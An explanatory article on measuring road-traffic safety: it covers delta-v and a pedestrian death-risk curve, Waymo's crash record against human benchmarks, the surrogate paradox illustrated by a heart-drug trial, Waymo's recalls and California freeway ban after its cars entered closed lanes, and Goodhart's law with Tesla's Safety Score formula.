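If a car hits a stationary car of the same mass at 50 km/h, each has a delta-v of 25 km/h. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and collide head-on, each has a delta-v of 50 km/h. If a lorry ten times as heavy replaces one of the cars in the head-on collision, the remaining car's delta-v rises to 91 km/h and the lorry's is 9 km/h. A car that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h barely slows, but the pedestrian's delta-v is about 48 km/h.

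Delta-v describes the vehicle, but a passenger's injuries also depend on how the body stops. Suppose a crash brings a car from 50 km/h to a stop. A belted passenger who slows down over 60 cm, as the front of the car crumples and the belt stretches, decelerates at an average of 16 g. An unbelted passenger who keeps moving and then stops within 10 cm against the dashboard averages 98 g.

Crash type matters largely because it affects speed and direction. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 72% of the side-on crashes to the police, but only 20% of the front-to-rear crashes and 7% of those in which a vehicle was reversing.

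### A pedestrian's risk of death

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Investigators had estimated each impact speed from evidence such as the car's data recorder and how far the pedestrian was thrown. For an average pedestrian and vehicle, the published results lie close to this curve, where v is the impact speed in km/h:

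P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.124(v − 68)))

| Impact speed | Risk of death |
| --- | --- |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 1% |
| 31 mph (50 km/h) | 10% |
| 37 mph (59 km/h) | 25% |
| 42 mph (68 km/h) | 50% |
| 53 mph (86 km/h) | 90% |

On this curve, slowing from 30 to 25 mph before impact cuts the risk of death from 8% to 3%. The risk of serious injury falls by about a third, from 50% to 32%, according to *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where both researchers work. The risk of death is therefore more sensitive to speed than the risk of serious injury.

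The crash databases contained too many severe cases, so Monfort and Mueller weighted them to match the severity of police-reported crashes nationally. Unreported crashes are still missing, so the true risk at low speeds is probably lower than estimated. The type of vehicle may matter too. The estimated risk of death was 2.7% at the bonnet height of a typical car and 12% at that of a typical pickup, although this difference was not statistically significant.

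The curve shows that crashes counted equally can carry very different risks of death. Suppose two cars are each travelling at 50 km/h before hitting a pedestrian. The first driver never brakes. The second brakes at 8 m/s² over the last 8 m and hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h. Each adds one crash to the record, but the pedestrian's risk of death is about 10% in the first crash and 0.8% in the second.

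### Why crashes can fall much faster than deaths

Fatal crashes involve a different mix of crash types than crashes overall. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, front-to-rear collisions made up 31% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements outside freeways. Pedestrians were involved in 2% and motorcyclists in 1%. In NHTSA's national count for 2023, pedestrians made up 18% of the 40,901 people killed and motorcyclists 15%.

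These figures suggest that a crash involving a pedestrian is roughly ten times as likely to be fatal as other crashes, although the figures cover different areas and one counts vehicles while the other counts people.

The mix of near-misses differs even more from the mix of fatal crashes. At the treated crossings in Bellevue, for example, rear-end conflicts outnumbered pedestrian conflicts by about 50 to 1.

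In a hypothetical set of 100 crashes, 90 are rear-end crashes, each with a 0.1% chance of a death, and ten involve pedestrians, each with a 5% chance. A new braking system prevents 80% of the rear-end crashes and none of the pedestrian crashes.

| | Crashes before | Crashes after | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end | 90 | 18 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
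| Pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | 0.59 | 0.518 |

Crashes fall by 72%, but expected deaths fall by only 12%. If the system instead prevented 80% of the pedestrian crashes and no rear-end ones, crashes would fall by 8% and expected deaths by 68%. Someone choosing by crash count would pick the first system, even though the second would prevent more deaths.

The rear-end crashes make up 90% of all the crashes but only 15% of the expected deaths. A crash count is a reliable guide to deaths only if a safety measure reduces every type of crash by about the same percentage, or if all types are about equally deadly.

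### Measures that include severity

One remedy is to estimate how bad a near-miss would have been if the road users had collided. Laureshyn and colleagues proposed extended delta-v for this in 2017. The analyst takes the speeds during the encounter, subtracts what each road user could lose by braking in the time remaining, and calculates the delta-v of the collision that would follow:

speed at impact = speed now − assumed braking × time left

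Suppose a car is one second from hitting a pedestrian and is assumed to brake at 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car would hit at 36 km/h and the pedestrian's delta-v would be 34 km/h. At 20 km/h, it would hit at less than 6 km/h and the delta-v would be about 5 km/h. Both encounters have a time-to-collision (TTC) of one second, but their extended delta-v values differ by about 29 km/h.

The result depends on the assumed braking, and a driver who hasn't seen the pedestrian won't brake. Laureshyn and colleagues tried the measure on observed traffic, which can show whether it picks out encounters that look dangerous, but not whether it predicts deaths.

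Another approach extends extreme value theory (EVT) to two variables. *A bivariate extreme value model for estimating crash frequency by severity using traffic conflicts* (2021), by Arun and colleagues, models the closeness of an encounter together with the delta-v a collision would have produced. The model can estimate the probability that an encounter ends in a collision above a chosen delta-v.

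Closeness and delta-v have to be modelled together because they may be related. Suppose 0.4% of close encounters would end in contact and 5% would have a high delta-v. If the two were independent, 0.02% would end in a severe crash, but the true figure could be far lower if the closest encounters were mostly between slow cars in queues.

Arun and colleagues compared their estimates with crash records at a few junctions. This is a more direct test than extended delta-v had received, but it can't be precise, because such a small set of junctions has very few severe crashes.

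Engineers can also apply an injury-risk curve to simulated impacts. They run the driving software through many dangerous encounters, record the speed of each collision, read the risk of death from the curve and add up the risks. For example, one version might hit four pedestrians at 20 mph, and another might hit one at 42 mph. The first version has four times as many crashes but about 0.05 expected deaths, compared with 0.5 for the second.

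The curve has some independent support. When Monfort and Mueller set the vehicle height to that of a typical car, their results came close to a curve other researchers had built from German crashes. But even an accurate curve will give wrong estimates if the simulated impact speeds are wrong.

Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the dangerous situation, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Software that doesn't speed or drive drunk removes the cause of many crashes in the first group, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The test also covers only crashes that people had, so it can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

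### Waymo's record as a test

Waymo's taxis have driven far enough without a human driver to test whether fewer minor crashes go with fewer severe ones. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences in Waymo's own published comparison with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

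| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The less severe outcomes correctly indicated an improvement here and, if anything, understated it. Among human drivers, 5.7% of the expected injury crashes are serious or fatal. At that share, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious or fatal ones, and the chance of three or fewer would be below 1%.

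Although there were only three crashes, the expected number is large enough for a clear result. If the human benchmark is right, the 95% range for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%. The edition of Waymo's figures through December 2025 gave similar reductions of 82%, 83% and 92% for the same three outcomes.

Those percentages imply that Waymo already had three serious crashes by December, so it added none in the next 100 million miles, when human drivers would have had about 20. Delayed records could explain part of this. Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious, and marks it as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

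Waymo has good reason not to rely on a count of all contacts. In 41% of the collisions it reported to the federal government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph. The federal rules also changed in June 2025, so companies no longer have to report some minor, low-cost crashes. Waymo (2025) explained in its release notes that this made further comparisons of all property damage impossible.

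### Large differences between crash types

The 82% reduction in airbag crashes is an average of very different changes.

| Crash type | Airbag crashes expected | Waymo | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | 241 | 12 | −95% |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | −100% |
| Sideways, such as lane changes | 23 | 3 | −87% |
| Front-to-rear | 57 | 34 | −41% |
| Secondary crash | 30 | 19 | Not significant |
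| Head-on | 13 | 9 | Not significant |

Front-to-rear crashes make up 13% of the expected airbag crashes but 43% of Waymo's. As in the worked example, this difference in mix means that the number of deaths per airbag crash in human records can't be applied to Waymo.

In this case, the change in mix is probably favourable overall. Intersection crashes, which include fast side impacts, fell by far more than front-to-rear crashes. Crashes that injured pedestrians were also 93% below the expected number, at 7 instead of 93. Head-on crashes can have a very high delta-v, but the record is too small to show an improvement in them.

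One likely reason for the differences is that software has more control over what its car hits than over what hits it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's vehicles were also hit from behind 40% less often, but the 95% confidence interval for that reduction includes zero.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo's benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, with more weight on the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. The company also raises the benchmark's injury crash rate because it assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% rather than 82%. Waymo does not correct the benchmark rates for airbag or serious crashes, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

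The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Per million miles, American drivers have 1.9 reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that records every crash its cars are in should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make its fleet look about 1.7 times as crash-prone as it is, relative to human drivers.

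One weakness of the comparison is that it leaves out crashes that involved no contact with the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup, which then fell onto the road below. If the Waymo wasn't hit, the rule would exclude this crash even if it had happened on a surface street. Human crash records also exclude vehicles that weren't hit, so the rule is consistent, but it would hide any tendency of automated cars to cause crashes around them.

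Teoh and colleagues provide the best independent check, although they depended on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, they found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. Judging which crashes people would have reported is subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

Their human injury rate, however, is only 1.49 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 3.77 in Waymo's latest benchmark. Against the lower rate, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be a 55% reduction, or 69% after the same correction for unreported crashes. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to Waymo's weighting towards dense districts, which is reasonable because crash rates are higher there. The reduction looks large with either benchmark, but its exact size depends on Waymo's choices.

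Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the reportable crashes had nobody inside, and 81% of those crashes caused no injury, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. If all the cars had been occupied and 55% of their crashes had caused no injury, Waymo's 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 74%. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes.

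Some critics look at citywide totals instead. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco's traffic injuries went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. These totals are fair evidence against the claim that robotaxis have already made the city safer, but they are little help in judging how safely the cars drive. If robotaxis covered 2% of the city's miles and had 80% fewer injuries per mile, total injuries would fall by 1.6%, which is less than the difference chance typically produces between two such years.

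The main criticism in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is of the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo makes no separate claim about fatal crashes, because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths but consists mostly of injuries that people survive.

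By late August 2026, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), Waymo vehicles had been involved in three fatal collisions and were not considered at fault in any of them:

- In San Francisco, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in standing traffic. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates the crash to January 2025.
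- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn. The rider fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off, as Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reported.
- A human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown against the side of a Waymo. This appears to be the Dallas crash in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*. Waymo said its car had slowed to about 5 mph.

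In the Tempe and Dallas crashes, the Waymo's own delta-v would have given almost no indication of a death. The pedestrian curve gives a risk below 0.1% at 5 mph, but the man in Dallas had already been hit by an SUV. Severity measures based on a single impact miss deaths like these.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national rate of 1.10 deaths partly because one fatal crash can involve several vehicles.) At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had two, excluding Dallas because it is outside the five areas.

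Two against six is a reduction of about two thirds, but the 95% range runs from 96% fewer to 21% more. The benchmark is also rough, because it isn't weighted by where Waymo drives. If Waymo's rate stayed at a third of the human rate, the difference would become statistically significant at around 410 million miles. Waymo would reach that mileage in early 2027 at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reports.

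## Why a better proxy score need not mean fewer deaths

A proxy that ranks junctions or fleets correctly can still incorrectly predict the effect of a change, such as rebuilding a junction or replacing a driver with software. Sometimes the proxy score improves while deaths rise.

Medical researchers therefore distinguish a correlate, which is associated with the outcome, from a surrogate, which must also reflect a treatment's effect on that outcome. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on why good surrogates are difficult to find, describes them as outcomes that researchers can measure fairly soon after a treatment and that reliably predict its effect on the outcome they care about.

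Windscreen wiper use correlates with crashes, because cars crash more in the rain. If a city removed the wipers from every car, wiper use would fall to zero and more people would die. A proxy can also miss an improvement. Seat belts prevent deaths without preventing any conflicts, so a conflict count would show no benefit from them.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a test on a surrogate can replace a test on the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* lists three of them. With conflicts as the surrogate and crashes as the outcome, they amount to this:

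1. Conflicts lead to crashes.
2. What a change does to conflicts makes a difference to what it does to crashes.
3. A conflict is as likely to end in a crash after the change as before it.

The third criterion is the hardest to meet. In symbols:

P(crash | conflict, after the change) = P(crash | conflict, before the change)

In Hauer's model, this means that the crash-to-conflict ratio π stays the same.

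The CONSORT guide calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that checking the third criterion requires crash data from before and after the change, and proxies are meant to avoid the need for such data.

It is practical to test whether a new driving system has the same ratio of crashes to conflicts as human drivers. Suppose human drivers crash in 1 conflict out of 1,000 and the system crashes in 3 out of 1,000. Over 3,000 conflicts, the system would average nine crashes, compared with three at the human ratio. Seven or more crashes would be enough to reject the human ratio at 95% confidence, and the system has a 79% chance of having that many. At 1,000 conflicts per million miles, this test takes 3 million miles. The same test on deaths would take about 500 million miles, because at the human ratios only 6 conflicts in a million end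 in a death.

### The surrogate paradox and the heart-drug trial

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that a treatment can make an outcome worse even when it improves the surrogate and an improved surrogate leads to a better outcome. This "surrogate paradox", as they named it, can occur even when the measure meets several established definitions of a surrogate. Evidence that a change reduces conflicts, and that conflicts cause crashes, therefore does not establish that the change reduces crashes.

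The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether they also reduced the risk of death. The trial enrolled survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none.

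The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug could suppress that patient's extra heartbeats. The comparison therefore included only patients in whom a drug had improved the proxy.

The researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them died. In the final analysis, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The 95% range for the ratio of the two risks is about 1.5 to 3.7, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

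The drugs had looked promising because extra heartbeats are correlated with sudden death. Damaged heart muscle can cause both, and suppressing the beats doesn't repair the muscle. Drugs of this type can also set off more dangerous rhythms in a damaged heart, which probably explains why the patients did worse than if they had taken nothing.

### How the paradox could arise on the road

In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele discussed how to avoid the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports three questions he proposed for anyone considering a surrogate, and all three apply to traffic.

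A treatment might do harm in ways the surrogate doesn't measure, as the heart drugs did. For example, a driver-assistance system that keeps a steady gap could reduce conflicts, but if the driver responds by looking at a phone, the remaining conflicts become more dangerous.

A surrogate and an outcome may be correlated only because something else causes both. For example, impatient drivers follow closely, which produces conflicts, and also run red lights, which produces crashes. A device that enforced a longer gap would reduce their conflicts but wouldn't stop them from running red lights. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, point out that an unobserved common cause can produce the paradox even if the treatment improves the surrogate on average and the surrogate improves the outcome on average. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate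 multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out common causes, so a surrogate can meet the criteria without any causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome.

Finally, VanderWeele asks whether the treatment might change the surrogate in one group while the surrogate affects the outcome in another. Suppose attentive drivers have 1,800 conflicts per million miles of traffic, with one crash, and distracted drivers have 200 conflicts, also with one crash. A new warning sound cuts the attentive drivers' conflicts to 800 but startles the distracted drivers, whose conflicts rise to 400. If each group's ratio of crashes to conflicts stays the same, total conflicts fall by 40% but crashes rise from 2 to 2.4. Fewer conflicts would mean fewer crashes within either group, but the reduction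 came among attentive drivers, whose conflicts are one-ninth as likely to end in a crash.

If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the analyst can be more confident in the surrogate, but this is still a judgement. Statistical checks help with that judgement but don't replace it. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that a surrogate can pass the tests of both main causal approaches and still be at risk of the surrogate paradox.

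### Starting conditions and evasive action

In 2011 Davis and colleagues proposed a causal model of traffic events that makes the weak link easier to find. Whether an encounter ends in a crash depends on its starting conditions, such as the speeds, the gap and how hard the car ahead brakes, and on the evasive action that follows. If u stands for the starting conditions and x for the evasive action, the model implies:

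P(crash) = Σ P(u) × P(x | u) × P(crash | u, x)

The sum runs over every combination of u and x. The last factor depends mostly on physics, so it stays the same as long as the tyres, the brakes and the road do. A change to the driver affects the other two factors.

A conflict count mainly measures how often dangerous starting conditions arise. The minimum time-to-collision (TTC) of an encounter also depends on evasive action, because braking early keeps it high. Neither measure gives the probability that nobody will brake in a future encounter.

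In the invented example of 2,000 conflicts and two crashes per million miles, suppose that 1,900 of the conflicts are mild and together lead to one crash, while the other 100 are severe and lead to the other. A new system follows other vehicles at a greater distance, which removes 1,000 of the mild conflicts and none of the severe ones.

Conflicts have halved. If the system's evasive action is no better or worse than a person's, the 900 mild conflicts lead to 0.47 crashes and the 100 severe ones still lead to one. Crashes fall by only 26%, and the crash-to-conflict ratio rises by almost half, only because the conflicts that disappeared were mild.

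Evasive action may change too. Suppose the software reacts in time to every hazard it recognises but fails to recognise 3 in 1,000, and hits those. The 1,000 conflicts remaining per million miles then produce three crashes, and deaths rise from 1.2 to 1.8 per 100 million miles. The table compares this case with others in which conflicts halve.

| What happens | Conflicts per million miles | Crashes per 1,000 conflicts | Deaths per 100 crashes | Deaths per 100 million miles |
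| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 2,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Only conflicts change | 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Crashes per conflict double | 1,000 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Crashes per conflict triple | 1,000 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Crashes per conflict triple, but each is a third as deadly | 1,000 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the software instead failed to recognise only 1 hazard in 5,000, the conflict count would still be 1,000, but deaths would fall to 0.12 per 100 million miles, a fifteenth of the rate with the worse software.

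### From human drivers to automated ones

Replacing a human driver with an automated driving system (ADS) changes both the starting conditions and the evasive action, so Prentice's third criterion is likely to exclude this kind of change.

Reaction time is the most obvious difference. Suppose a car cuts in 10 m ahead while travelling 7 m/s slower. The TTC is 1.4 s, which usually counts as a conflict. An ADS that reacts in 0.3 s has 7.9 m left and must brake at 3.1 m/s² to avoid contact, which is firm but routine. A person who reacts in 1 s has 3 m left and must brake at 8.2 m/s², close to the limit for a car on a dry road. Applying the human crash-to-conflict ratio to the ADS would therefore overestimate the danger here, but it would underestimate the danger from hazards that only a person would recognise.

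Keeping a longer following distance can increase the number of conflicts. At 25 m/s, a cautious system that stays two seconds behind the car ahead leaves a gap of 50 m. Other drivers may cut into that gap, some of them closely enough to cause a conflict. The system could then have more conflicts than a tailgater, who leaves no room to cut in.

The people around an automated car also adapt to it. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always give way, they may step out with less margin, and the software will have to handle starting conditions that few human drivers faced. A driver following a robotaxi may not expect it to stop where a human driver would have kept going. These reactions could change as automated cars become more common, so even a ratio measured on an ADS now might be wrong in a few years.

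To test whether the ratio of crashes to conflicts is the same for human drivers and automated cars, researchers would have to record both on the same roads, count conflicts the same way, and compare the two ratios. Anis and colleagues can't make that comparison with their Miami data, because they predicted low times-to-collision, not crashes.

The study provides indirect evidence that the relation between movement and risk varies. Its model fitted better when the effects of speed, distance and other factors could differ between groups of sites. For encounters between vehicles, deceleration was among the main influences on risk along stretches of road but not at junctions, where speed and distance dominated. If the relation differs between roads and junctions, there is little reason to assume that it stays the same when the driver changes.

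Waymo's crash record allows a rough test of whether ratios from human driving hold for its vehicles once a crash has happened. The ratio of airbag crashes to injury crashes was almost the same (43% for human drivers, 44% for Waymo), but the share of serious injuries differed. Because the comparison starts from crashes, it can't test the number of crashes per conflict, the step that depends most on how the software reacts.

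### A software update is a change too

The same problem arises when a company updates its software, even if the car and the streets stay the same. In August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. Its cars already had features to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

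Waymo described this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The new prediction method may well have been better on average. A developer who judged it only by prediction accuracy would have missed the harm, which came from how another part of the software used the predictions.

A conflict count would probably have missed this danger too. The bus is stopped in another lane, so a car passing it is on a collision course only if a child walks out from in front of the bus, and most of the time no child does.

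Waymo installed a correction in November 2025. A year later, after many further incidents, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the correction, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into lanes where construction was under way.

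Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It changed the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

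The entries resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

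On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said that none involved a collision or an injury.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for the way its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. Unlike the closed-lane recall, this one followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this on 6 November.

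### What the usual measures would have shown

Crash counts leave out entries that don't end in a collision. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported the ban alongside the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo vehicles had been in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California by 19 November. Without the miles each company drove, that count mostly reflects Waymo having the most cars on the road.

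A serious danger in construction zones could barely change the crash rate. The two recalls describe 24 entries in all. If, for illustration, each had a 5% chance of hitting a worker and 30% of such collisions were fatal, the expected number of collisions would be 1.2, which would add only 0.2% to the 536 Californian crashes. The expected number of deaths would be 0.36. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 208 million miles a year, over which the national fatality rate implies 2.3 deaths for human drivers. The deaths expected from the construction-zone entries would be about a sixth of that number.

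TTC would have registered a car's entry into a closed lane only if a person, vehicle or object was in the car's path. A closed lane may be empty for hundreds of metres, so a car in it has an infinite TTC and may have fewer conflicts per mile than a car in the traffic next to it. Suppose a car is travelling through the closed lane at 55 mph (89 km/h) when a worker steps out from behind a lorry 30 m ahead. TTC drops from infinity to 1.2 s. If the car reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 7 m/s², it still hits the worker at about 61 km/h, a speed at which the pedestrian curve gives a 30% risk of death.

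Hard-braking counts depend on the car detecting a hazard. In the entries where the software didn't recognise the construction zone, it would not have braked for it. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up as it drove through a construction zone in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The corrected software slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone. If some of those slowdowns are abrupt, the correction would increase the hard-braking count while making the car safer.

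California's other new measures would also have missed most of these events, because nobody takes over when there is no driver aboard, and a car that drives on through the cones is not immobilised.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop. Here too, any proxy measure that doesn't account for the water would score gentle slowing as good driving.

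The most direct measure is the share of closed lanes the cars enter among those they encounter. Eleven entries in 100 closures would be alarming, while 11 in 100,000 might be better than human drivers manage. A conventional proxy such as TTC works for many kinds of danger but may miss this one, while a count of closed-lane entries is useless for any other. Safety engineers can choose the specific measure only once they know about the danger, and in this case they learned of it only after several cars had driven into construction zones.

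In this case, the usual measures could stay good or improve while a danger persisted. This is a weaker failure than a surrogate paradox, which would require evidence that freeway driving had increased deaths or injuries, and there is no such evidence.

### The regulator's case and the company's

The DMV said that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The department stressed that this happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. It didn't need to estimate how often such entries lead to a death because, like the investigators at Reagan National Airport, it could point to a specific way people could be killed.

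Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In earlier disputes, the company has defended itself by citing its overall record of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. After filing the recalls, it described them as standard steps in improving its technology (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

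The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. With 24 entries and no collision, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision per entry is about 12%. The real limit is higher because several cars entered the same closure on the same day, so those entries aren't independent. Waymo's overall record doesn't resolve the DMV's concern either, because its published comparison covers surface streets, where cars pass roadworks at much lower speeds.

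Waymo's better argument is that the ban could cause more deaths than it prevents if passengers switch to human drivers on the same freeways. Those drivers speed, look at their phones and sometimes crash into construction zones too. Testing this would require a fatality rate for Waymo on freeways, and the company hasn't driven nearly far enough on them to have one.

In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, welcomed the firmer approach because he found the incidents concerning. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said the data show that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers, but that they often can't understand context.

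On the available evidence, the DMV had the stronger case for a temporary restriction. The first correction had not stopped the entries, a single collision could kill a worker, and the order let Waymo keep operating on the surface streets where its record is good. The DMV did not have to show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways before acting, and the evidence doesn't establish that they are.

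The California restriction remains until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The closed-lane recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The interim remedy was to keep them off freeways, and on 30 November freeway rides were still suspended while Waymo worked on a lasting remedy.

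## What happens when a system is tuned to a proxy

Waymo's engineers were not trying to raise a proxy score when their cars drove into closed lanes, but people who do try may find ways that are easier than driving more safely. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it measured once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Unlike the surrogate paradox, Goodhart's law requires someone to aim at the proxy.

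Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms of Goodhart's law, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the measure's errors, with harm more likely when rare errors can be enormous. Time-to-collision (TTC) has small errors, such as counting an ordinary stop as a conflict, but it can also have very large ones, such as a pedestrian the software never detects, who therefore never lowers the TTC.

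### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla introduced its Safety Score in September 2021 and used it to decide which owners could try a test version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) driver-assistance system. It published the whole formula. Crider (2021), in *Tesla Applies A Gamification Strategy To Safe Driving*, reported that Tesla had derived it from 6 billion miles of driving. The current version 3.0, which Tesla's *Safety Score* page sets out, draws on 26.5 billion miles. With rounded coefficients, it is:

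PCF = 0.328 × 1.259^H × 1.0078^T × 1.0019^F × 1.181^D × 1.030^N × 1.040^S × 1.011^U

Safety Score = 118.83 − 57.44 × PCF

PCF is the predicted number of collisions per million miles. H is hard braking, T aggressive turning, F unsafe following, N late-night driving, S excessive speeding and U driving unbuckled, all as percentages. D is 1 if the car shut off its driver assistance because the driver ignored repeated warnings, and 0 otherwise. A driver with zero on every variable has a PCF of 0.33 and a score of 100.

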